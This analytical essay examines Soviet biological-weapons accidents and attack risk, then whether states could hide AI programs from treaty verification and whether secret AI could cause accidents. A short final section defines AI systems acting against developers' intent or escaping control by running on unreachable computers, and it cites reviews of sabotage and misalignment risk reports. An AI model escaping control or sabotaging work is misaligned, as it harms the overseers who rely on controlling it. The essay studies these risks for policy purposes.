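The 1971 outbreak in Aralsk, then a port on the Aral Sea, is the best candidate for a second fatal release from the Soviet program. Ten people caught smallpox and three died. The Soviet government did not report the cases to WHO, as international rules required. The outside world got the details in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published a secret Soviet medical report in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*. Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a Kazakh institute, had given them the report.

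The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries technician who had crossed the sea in July on a research ship, the Lev Berg. She fell ill soon after she came home in early August and infected her brother. Local officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people, as Tucker and Zilinskas recount in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (2002). They thought the virus had come from Afghanistan, where smallpox was still circulating, and that the technician had caught it at one of the ship's ports of call. They did not know that the army tested biological weapons on an island in the same sea.

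Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, interviewed some of the survivors and argued instead that a test on or about 30 July had gone wrong and that the wind had carried the virus to the ship, where the technician was spending long hours on deck. Atshabar finds the Afghan explanation less plausible because the disease would have had to pass through Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and neither republic reported a case. But the Soviet Union often left epidemics unreported and hid the one in Aralsk too, which weakens this argument.

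A better reason to suspect the test site is the testimony of Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had blamed meat for the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that he told a Moscow newspaper in late 2001, "They were testing a strong strain of smallpox." He said he then heard of unexplained deaths in Aralsk, and that a research boat had come within 15 kilometers of the island. Burgasov had misled people about anthrax for years, but this admission embarrassed his own side. He did not give the year of the test. No test records have appeared, so the case is circumstantial, but a weapons test is the most likely source.

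Atshabar also blames the tests for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope in 1984 and 1989. He offers little support for this, and the official diagnosis was a bacterial infection of animals, which could have occurred without a weapons test.

The program also endangered its own staff. In 1983 a leak contaminated part of the tularemia plant that Alibek directed, and he went in alone to inspect the suspect room, as Hollon recounts in *Ken Alibek*. Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Koltsovo, died in 1988 after accidentally pricking himself while working with the Marburg virus, according to Alibek's memoir. Nobody has a full count of such cases.

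### The influenza of 1977

A much larger accident may have begun in China or the Soviet Union in 1977. That May, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeastern China. It soon reached the Soviet Union, which was the first country to report it to WHO, and then spread around the world. It mostly affected people aged 26 or younger. Older people were largely immune, probably because they had been exposed to related viruses before. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared its genes with those of older strains and found it almost identical to viruses from about 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so a virus that had been circulating for a quarter of a century should have been quite different.

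In 2026 a team led from the University of California San Diego measured how natural selection had acted on several viruses before they caused outbreaks in people. According to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*, only the 1977 strain had mutations resembling those of viruses grown in cell cultures or laboratory animals. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist outside the team, told The New York Times (2026) that the finding was "very cool" but that the method "isn't a magic wand", because samples capture only part of a virus's evolution.

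Even a clear genetic sign of laboratory growth cannot show how the virus got out. Dhawan and colleagues treat the case as an accidental release during laboratory work. Rozo and Gronvall think a failed vaccine trial is more likely. They note that the virus appeared in three places in China at almost the same time, which fits poorly with a single laboratory accident. Soviet and Chinese scientists were testing live, weakened influenza vaccines in those years, and an outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had revived interest in protection against H1N1. C. M. Chu, a former head of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told an American virologist that the virus came from trials in which several thousand military recruits had been exposed to live H1N1. Chu was in a position to know, though his account is secondhand.

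Rozo and Gronvall also considered a deliberate attack. The influenza virus could disable young soldiers. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76 percent, fell ill within nine days, and the academy suspended training. But experts do not believe that Biopreparat seriously pursued influenza as a weapon, and an attacker could not have kept the virus from infecting his own troops.

The 1977 influenza was mild. Rozo and Gronvall give a death rate below 5 per 100,000 people, slightly less than that of seasonal influenza. But in a country of 220 million, about the population of the United States at the time, a rate of 5 per 100,000 would mean 11,000 deaths. Some of those people might have died of another strain that winter, so the number of deaths the virus added is unknown, but it could easily be many times the toll at Sverdlovsk. If so, the deadliest accident in this history probably came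 from an attempt to make a vaccine, not from a weapons program.

### Accidents elsewhere

Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 accidental releases from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. People outside the laboratory fell ill in 56 of them, and 29 caused deaths. Several of the largest releases were unrelated to weapons.

- In 1955 the American company Cutter sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which left 164 people severely paralyzed and killed 10.
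- In 1995 an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300 in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus matched a strain that local laboratories used, but later outbreaks of closely related viruses cast some doubt on a laboratory origin.
- In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long-lasting fever. By late 2020 more than 10,500 people had tested positive. The authorities reported no deaths.

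If Covid-19 had come from a laboratory, it would outweigh every other entry. The pandemic killed more than 25 million people, according to The New York Times. In February 2026 a group of experts working for WHO favored an origin in bats and market animals, while the director of the US National Institutes of Health said the evidence made him certain of a laboratory leak. The San Diego team found no sign that the virus had been grown in a laboratory. Their method cannot rule out every kind of accident, because it would probably miss a wild virus that infected a researcher before anyone had grown it for long. The published evidence favors an animal source, and it would be a mistake to count Covid-19 as a known accident.

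### What can 64 quiet years establish?

There was no confirmed large-scale Soviet biological attack in the 64 years from 1928, when the program began, to 1992. This is weaker evidence that the danger was small than it seems.

If the chance of an attack was the same every year, *p*, and the years were independent, the chance of getting through all 64 years without an attack was (1 − *p*)^64. That falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 4.6 percent. The record therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the annual chance was under about 4.6 percent. At 4.6 percent a year, the chance of an attack in any given decade would be better than one in three.

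The 4.6 percent figure is an upper limit. The true annual chance may have been far lower, but the record cannot show how much lower. If the chance had been 1 percent a year, 64 years without an event would have been slightly more likely than not.

Both assumptions are also doubtful. The enlarged program, with its mobilization plants, existed only from the early 1970s, and twenty years without an attack are compatible with an annual chance of attack of up to about 14 percent. The danger also varied from year to year, so a long peace includes fewer real tests than years. If, for example, almost all the risk came in five serious crises, the lack of an attack in any of them would be compatible with a chance of up to 45 percent in each.

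The table compares the deaths at Sverdlovsk with three hypothetical cases. Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The chances and death tolls in the last three rows are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

| | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, averaged over 64 years | Happened once | 66 | About 1 |
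| Large attack | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Smaller, less likely attack | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Escape of a contagious agent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |

A 1 percent annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people means an average of 1,000 deaths a year, a thousand times the yearly average from the accident. The two averages would be equal if the annual chance of such an attack were about 1 in 100,000. It would take some 300,000 years without an attack to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance was that low. The historical record is far too short for that, so any argument that the risk was that small has to rest on Soviet motives and military planning.

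So accidents did more harm in the Soviet case, while attacks may have been the greater danger. But the accidents that happened are also a poor guide to the worst that could have happened. The program worked with smallpox, which spreads between people, as well as anthrax, which does not. The 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk stopped at ten cases after mass vaccination. Countries gave up routine smallpox vaccination as the disease disappeared, so an escape in the late 1980s would have reached a far less protected population. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape that killed 10 million people would be enough to make accidents the greater danger. Covid-19 showed that a contagious disease can kill that many people, but nobody knows how likely such an escape was. An attacker could choose a contagious agent, which would raise the expected deaths from deliberate use too.

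### Could another wind have killed hundreds of thousands?

Alibek told Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak could have killed hundreds of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city that day. If he was right, the accident came close to killing as many people as a nuclear attack could, and the danger was far greater than the 66 deaths suggest.

The pattern of illness makes a toll of hundreds of thousands very hard to believe. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores escaped, but critics have called that too low, so the calculation below does not rely on their estimate. About 2 percent of the workers fell ill in the pipe shop of the ceramics factory, which lay in the path of the cloud. If all 1.2 million people in Sverdlovsk had faced the same risk, there would have been about 24,000 cases. Even that figure assumes that the cloud covered the whole city,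 when it actually affected only a narrow strip.

People close to the compound would have inhaled more than the workers in the pipe shop, and a different wind might have carried the cloud over more crowded districts. If these differences had multiplied the toll by ten, about 660 people would have died. Even 200,000 deaths would require a multiplier of about 3,000.

A 2001 report in Dawn is more careful, saying that the wind was brisk and blew away from the city center, and that if it had been slower or had come from the other direction, "many more might have died." That claim is reasonable. Luck probably saved hundreds of people, and perhaps more, but there is no good evidence that it saved hundreds of thousands. A much larger release could have done worse damage, but because of its size rather than a change in the wind.

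### Did anyone want to use the weapons?

Cross and Carus argue that biological warfare has been rare mainly because the weapons have little military value. They give less weight to the taboo against germ weapons, which other scholars consider decisive. In their view, governments readily sign bans on weapons that seem useless, especially if signing brings diplomatic credit. Britain, France and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones. They also observe that scientific advisers often started programs with only a vague idea of what the weapons were for, leaving the military to look for a purpose afterward.

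If they are right, "restraint" is too generous a word, because a general gives up nothing by leaving a useless weapon in storage. This would also support the claim that accidents are the main danger, since an attack would be both less likely and less deadly. In the table, an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and a toll of 10,000 has the same expected deaths as Sverdlovsk. Cross and Carus expect any future use to take the form of assassination, sabotage or attacks on farming, most of which would kill far fewer than 10,000 people.

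But if a government avoided biological weapons only because they were unreliable, and not on moral grounds, better weapons might change its mind. Cross and Carus doubt that new technology will have this effect. They count ten active offensive programs in the late 1970s, the most at any time, and the number has fallen since, even though biology has advanced enormously. The decline is encouraging, but the programs are few and secret, and Cross and Carus themselves stress how often intelligence agencies have misjudged them.

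Their argument is also partly circular. They infer that the weapons lack value partly because states have seldom used them, and then explain the lack of use by the lack of value. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. The decisions of three nuclear powers to close their biological programs are better evidence that the weapons lack value, because those governments had studied them.

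The Soviet Union is the hardest case for this explanation. Cross and Carus call its program anomalous because it was so large and lasted so long. Soviet commanders may have shared the common view that the weapons were of little use and let the program continue because it had money and sponsors, in which case an attack was always unlikely. Or they may have kept the weapons for a total war that never came, in which case we can infer little from the peace of the 1970s and 1980s about what they would have done in such a war. There is too little evidence on Soviet military planning to decide between these, which is a good reason not to treat the chance of an attack as negligible.

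### Did secrecy cause accidents or hide them?

Laboratories that are not secret can also be unsafe. In 1978, the year before the Sverdlovsk leak, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in Britain, caught smallpox and died. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that held the virus. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had most likely traveled through a poorly maintained service duct. Experts disputed this in court, where the university was acquitted of breaking safety law, and the exact route remains uncertain.

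In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm near Pirbright, in southern England. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but a vaccine company and a government institute at Pirbright both worked with it. Investigators found that a damaged drain had let contaminated waste into the ground, and concluded that vehicles had probably carried infected mud to farms. Dhawan and colleagues write that the damage to the pipes was already known, but nobody had repaired them. Vets and farmers killed 1,578 animals, and the outbreak cost about £200 million. The company and the institute blamed each other.

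The duct and the drain, like the missing filter at Sverdlovsk, were ordinary equipment that someone should have maintained. Open countries have such accidents too, and may appear to have more because they report them. The outbreak in Aralsk was missing from international records for thirty years. To compare accident rates fairly, researchers would need to know how many laboratories handled dangerous agents, for how long, and how many accidents each had. Nobody has those figures for the Soviet program, so there is no reliable evidence that its laboratories failed more often than British or American ones.

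Secrecy probably made the Soviet sites less safe. No civilian inspector could order the army to move anthrax production away from apartment blocks, and residents who did not know about the plant could not object to it. Staff at one site would have had trouble learning from an accident at another if they were not allowed to hear of it. Britain reformed its rules for work with dangerous pathogens after Janet Parker died of smallpox in 1978. The Soviet army, however, kept testing weapons on Vozrozhdeniya Island for two decades after the 1971 smallpox deaths in Aralsk, which were suspected to have resulted from a test there.

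Secret programs can also take precautions. The Soviet army vaccinated its anthrax workers, put its test site on a remote island and closed the production plant at Compound 19 after the leak. Openness helps only if somebody acts on what they know, which did not happen with the neglected drains at Pirbright. Companies also keep secrets. In the 1950s a second American manufacturer, Wyeth, produced polio vaccine that caused 37 cases of polio, and according to Dhawan and colleagues the report on it never reached the public health authorities.

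The evidence is clearer on what happens after an accident. Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, argues that secrecy "can directly cause delayed diagnosis in fatal epidemics", with Sverdlovsk as one of her examples. Secrecy did less damage to the medical response in Aralsk than in Sverdlovsk. Smallpox has a distinctive rash and spreads from person to person, so doctors in Aralsk could quarantine patients and vaccinate the city without knowing where the first case had come from. In Sverdlovsk, doctors needed to know the source to work out who was at risk. The Soviet authorities could respond quickly to an epidemic when they had no laboratory to protect. After a Soviet artist brought smallpox home from India in December 1959, the KGB traced his contacts, officials isolated thousands of people, and a passenger flight to Paris had to turn back (Daily Herald,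 *Moscow's secrecy about a suspected plague case follows a pattern*, 2026).

Hiding an outbreak from the public has different effects from hiding it from doctors. A government can keep an outbreak secret from foreigners and still contain it if the people treating the sick know what they are facing, but in 1979 the army did not tell the doctors either.

### How a stockpile links the two dangers

The same material makes both accident and attack possible, so they are not really alternatives. Atshabar writes in his foreword to the Aralsk documents that the anthrax the Soviet army buried on its Aral Sea island in the late 1980s came from a stockpile in Russia. Soviet leaders could have ordered an attack with that stockpile for as long as it existed, whatever their predecessors had intended in creating it.

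Control of a weapon can pass quickly to different people. In August 1991 Defense Minister Yazov, who had argued the year before against admitting anything to the West, joined a coup attempt against Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, and there is no sign that the plotters considered using biological weapons. But if they had won, Gorbachev's character would have been little reason to expect Soviet restraint.

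The spores remained dangerous even after burial. Tucker and Zilinskas report that by late 2001 the shrinking Aral Sea had left the island joined to the mainland, and local people were visiting the abandoned test site to collect scrap metal. Until the American cleanup the following year, a scavenger might have disturbed the spores by accident, or someone might have gone there to steal them.

A country can reduce the risks of both accident and deliberate use by keeping no stockpile and relying on mobilization plants, as Cross and Carus say large programs tend to do. An idle plant holds little agent that could leak and no weapons ready to use. But this postpones the danger until a crisis, when crews with little recent practice would have to rush to make agents by the ton. A serious accident would then be most likely just as leaders were deciding whether to attack. Dismantling the plants would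 have lowered both risks, whereas better filters would have lowered only the risk of an accident.

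## Could a state hide an AI program as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat?

The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat by disguising what people did inside buildings that anyone could see. A state could probably hide a small AI research project more easily. It would have much more trouble hiding a data center large enough to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. But outsiders who found the data center might still not learn what it was for, and the Soviet deception relied on the same difficulty of telling what a facility is used for.

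### The Soviet case in AI policy

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. It treats the Biological Weapons Convention as the cautionary example. The convention has no inspectors, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors can visit sites and report what they find. The paper concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification.

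The lesson is sound, but some of the details are wrong. Wasil and colleagues write that Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people, but Smithson puts its share of the program's staff at roughly 30,000. They also present germ-armed intercontinental missiles as fact, although historians dispute them. They say the program came to light only after Pasechnik defected, but Washington had been publicly accusing Moscow since 1984 of running one. The last mistake matters most for AI because it implies that governments had no warning. They had some, but could not judge the program's size or convince doubters.

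Campaigners for international "red lines" on AI, limits that no developer may cross, have cited the same treaty as an encouraging example of cooperation between hostile powers. Critics replied that the treaty is a poor model because the Soviet Union was secretly breaking it, and the campaigners answered that they also want verification and enforcement. The critics are right about the treaty, but some of them say the Soviet expansion began just after the signing, when in fact the Central Committee had approved it months earlier. The Soviet Union was therefore already planning to cheat when it signed, and the lack of inspectors let it join anyway.

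*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a member can also leave the treaty lawfully, with three months' notice and a statement to the UN Security Council, but that none ever has. Withdrawing would have drawn attention to the Soviet program, while staying in and cheating carried little risk.

### What can outsiders see?

| | Soviet biological program | Large AI training run | Small AI research project |
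|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 40 to 50 | One or a few large data centers | One room |
| Key supplies | Mostly made at home | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | A handful of chips |
| People | About 65,000, most of them unaware of the purpose | Specialists, builders and suppliers | A few specialists |
| Hardest thing to learn | What the staff were doing | What the chips are doing | That the project exists |

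Developers train a frontier model by running tens of thousands of specialized chips together for months. Researchers often measure this computing power, or compute, in units of the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, including their servers and network equipment. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and analysts recognize data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment.

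*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this evidence fades as a site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one test and that intelligence agencies may do better.

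A government trying to hide a site could also do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Chip records suggest a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI knows less about where the chips are, and has matched only 15 percent of them to particular buildings.

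Teague and colleagues considered the seabed as a hiding place. Cold water would solve the cooling problem, and existing kinds of cable could carry the power, but maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Technicians could not replace parts inside a sealed underwater capsule. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another kind of industry.

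An ordinary commercial data center would be an even better disguise, just as a working drug factory was a good disguise for weapons capacity. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI also says on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who is using it, because companies rent compute from one another and sometimes keep the deals secret. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI compute between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

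### How small could a secret project be?

Research requires far less equipment than training a frontier model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 technical innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and uses the original papers to estimate how much compute each innovation's experiments took. About half would have been possible on eight H100 GPUs.

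Even a strict treaty might leave a project this small unmonitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Half of Barnett's innovations would have fitted under that limit, so the draft also bans some kinds of research outright.

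Barnett's estimates probably make secret research look easier than it is. They cover published experiments, but not the failures that preceded them or later full-scale tests. The median amount of hardware used to develop an innovation was also roughly doubling every year, and would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if that continued.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a further reason for doubt. It estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both depends on how much compute a developer has. A secret team with eight chips might come up with such an idea but be unable to tell how valuable it was.

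Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers both findings and still judges AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs few of them. This is probably right for a small laboratory but less convincing for a program with Biopreparat's ambitions. A state that wanted to turn its discoveries into a frontier model would need a large cluster of chips made by foreign companies, whereas Soviet scientists could hand their work to a factory at home.

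### Which checks would have worked against Biopreparat?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialized memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how they could do this mainly with methods that closely resemble those used in nuclear arms control.

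Tracking physical inputs would have failed against Biopreparat, because bacteria multiply from a small culture and Soviet industry supplied most of the program's equipment, though Smithson notes that the trade ministry secretly bought some abroad. Tracking chips should work much better for AI, at least when the chips are new.

Its weakness is that the number of chips that matters may fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, too few for satellites to find. If much of the measured progress depends on scale, small clusters will benefit less and the decline will be slower.

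Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. How much inspectors can learn depends on the terms of the visit. At Biopreparat, the hosts had time to prepare and could close off rooms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host may not refuse, though no member has ever used this right.

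Iraq is a better precedent for intrusive inspections. Smithson credits UN inspectors with forcing Iraq to admit in the 1990s that it had made biological weapons, while Kelly, the British inspector, gave more credit to a defector. Inspectors probably needed both their access and the defector's information, but Iraq at least shows that biological inspections can succeed.

Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge the purpose of a fermenter, but they also have to learn what the chips are computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Inspectors could then check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around this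 technology until engineers have developed it much further. Their proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes a small research laboratory.

The 1991 visitors learned most from talking to technical staff at Koltsovo, but few of the program's employees knew enough to reveal it. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. Scientists at the second level heard that their work was for defense against an American program, and they learned that it was offensive only at the third. Engineers on a secret AI training run would know that they were training a large model, but their managers could tell them that the government had declared the run.

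Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. Soviet scientists who objected to their work had nowhere to take their objections, because censors controlled the press, the parliament approved whatever the party wanted, and only a few trusted scientists could travel abroad. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. An offer of asylum for the whole family might have led someone like Pasechnik to defect sooner. Legal protection within the Soviet Union would have been useless, because the state was breaking the treaty.

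This method also works less well for smaller projects. Suppose that each person who understands a secret project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any year. With 5,000 such people, the chance of exposure is about 39 percent a year. With 200, it is about 2 percent. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, which would further reduce the number of possible informants.

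Western intelligence agencies needed émigrés to draw their attention to Sverdlovsk. They would have other leads on an AI project, such as chip purchases, rented computing time and the hiring of specialists. A treaty could help by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites, as American and Soviet nuclear agreements did from the 1970s.

Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs in monitored data centers for unfamiliar methods. This would limit secret research even if inspectors never found it. A hidden team could still make discoveries, but to use them on a large scale it would have to risk detection in those data centers or assemble a large cluster of its own. The Soviet program did not face this constraint, because the army and Biopreparat controlled their own factories.

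### Could Russia, Iran or North Korea do it?

Russia, Iran and North Korea are far behind the United States and China in AI, and none of them makes frontier chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, so these states have to buy or smuggle them. The number they have is not publicly known. In the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 1.12 million of the chips without a traced owner are in China, and Russia, Iran and North Korea are not listed separately.

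All three could build a modest cluster. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, before any smuggler's markup, and would draw about one megawatt. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about four months. Satellites would probably miss the site. But the resulting model would be far behind the frontier of late 2026, and the government could download a better one for free.

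A hidden program in one of these countries would therefore make more sense if it started from somebody else's model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, which anyone can copy and modify. Scher estimates that the methods known to the open-source community are perhaps several months behind the frontier, and doubts that AI companies could stop a well-resourced state from stealing their unpublished models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett adds that American export controls are unlikely to slow research on algorithms in rival states, which already have enough hardware for it, though this is a safer claim about China than about North Korea.

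The Soviet Union also started behind. The KGB obtained foreign strains for Soviet biologists, but none of the strains they genetically engineered had entered the army's stockpiles by 1990. A lagging AI program could likewise spend a lot of money and discover little. But a stolen model would be useful almost immediately, whereas Soviet scientists still needed years of work after receiving a foreign strain. Chip shortages would limit how many copies of the model the state could run and how much it could improve them.

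Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear program in 2002. International inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and UN sanctions followed. Exiles might expose a secret AI project in the same way, but inspectors at a one-megawatt site would find much less than at a nuclear plant, and the staff could already have copied the model elsewhere.

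### Are AI agreements premature?

James Lewis of the think tank CEPA calls proposals for AI agreements "premature". He argues that Cold War leaders negotiated because they remembered one world war and the Cuban missile crisis made them fear another. He sees no shared fear of AI and little sign that China or Russia wants serious talks. He also argues that nobody yet understands the technology well enough to set lasting limits, and that compliance would be hard to verify. He would prefer to add to existing treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

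Lewis gets some of the history wrong. He cites the American bombing of a drug factory in Sudan as a mistake about biological weapons, but the United States suspected the factory of making an ingredient for chemical weapons. He also writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan used them against China, and the Tokyo subway attack used nerve gas. These errors do not undermine his argument about present politics. His alternative has a larger problem, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to enforce whatever its members might add about AI.

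Daley, who favors limited monitoring, says better technology can make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors may see. Opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

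Daley argues that nobody can prove the absence of cheating, so an agreement should aim to catch significant cheating early enough to respond. Partial checks might then be enough to deter it. Soviet leaders broke the biological weapons treaty partly because they thought exposure was unlikely, and even a small risk of a surprise inspection would have changed that calculation.

But exposure only helps if it has consequences for the violator. Years of public accusations and private protests did not stop the Soviet program. As Baker and colleagues point out, a cheating government would also choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so perfect records of new chips would do little good if it could use old, unregistered ones.

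Late detection is a greater problem for AI than it was for biology. Pasechnik's warning came fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, when there were still plants to close. If inspectors find a banned training run after the developers have finished and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". Partial checks could therefore deter a large project that takes many months and needs thousands of chips, but they are much less likely to deter a small one.

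### Secrecy without a treaty to break

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft treaty does not exist. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a system anyone may build.

A government that hides an AI program today may therefore be breaking no international agreement. Its program would then be more like the anthrax plant that Meselson saw at Fort Detrick in 1963, which was secret but violated no treaty, than like Biopreparat. Governments keep military software secret for many ordinary reasons, so secrecy alone is poor evidence of a dangerous project. If no agreement covers the program, an employee worried about the work would have no treaty violation to report, and other governments would have no right to ask for a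 visit.

If governments agree on limits, they will have to find out what each has already built. The false Soviet declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention is a good reason not to rely on each other's word. Scher and colleagues think states probably had no large secret AI facilities in 2025, but may build them once they recognize how much power AI could bring. The more chips companies sell before anyone keeps a register of them, the more inspectors will have to trace when an agreement begins.

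## Could a secret AI program cause a disaster by accident?

An AI accident is unintended harm from a system that its developers or users meant to control. The system might act against their intent while carrying out a task they set. It might also escape their control, for example by running on computers they cannot reach, or fail in a critical use such as air defense or a power grid. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital does harm on purpose, which is misuse rather than an accident.

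The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that policymakers have started to deal with misuse but know less about misalignment. The leak at Compound 19 is not a close parallel to misalignment. The anthrax probably escaped because a filter was missing, but a misaligned system can do harm even when every part works as its engineers designed it.

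The argument from Sverdlovsk to AI has four steps. A state acquires a system that could do serious damage. Secrecy keeps out testers who might have found and reported its faults. Then someone makes an error, or the system does something nobody expected. Officials hide what happened, so the people who could limit the damage find out too late. The argument depends on secrecy weakening either testing or the response, because otherwise a secret program would be no more dangerous than an open one with the same system.

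### Is the system capable enough?

The best evidence on how dangerous current systems are comes from companies that let outsiders check their work. The American developer Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, which are reviewed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed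 that the risk from older models was low, citing their limited capabilities.

This reason also applies to states well behind the leaders, because a weak system is limited whoever owns it. These states get much of the same protection even without a safety team. If the risk were low because of good safeguards instead, a secret program without them would be in danger at once.

The protection is weakening. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as very low in February 2026 and raised the rating to low in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the risk that AI systems could speed up AI research, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already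 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Lagging states are also not very far behind. AISI tested two leading open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the same gap held for other skills, any state could download the equivalent of a July 2026 model between November 2026 and February 2027. Going by METR's judgment, the catastrophic risk from such a model would probably still be low. The danger would grow once lagging states had systems so capable that only good safeguards kept them safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and the closest country after China in perhaps two years. A state could also eliminate its lag by stealing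 a leading model.

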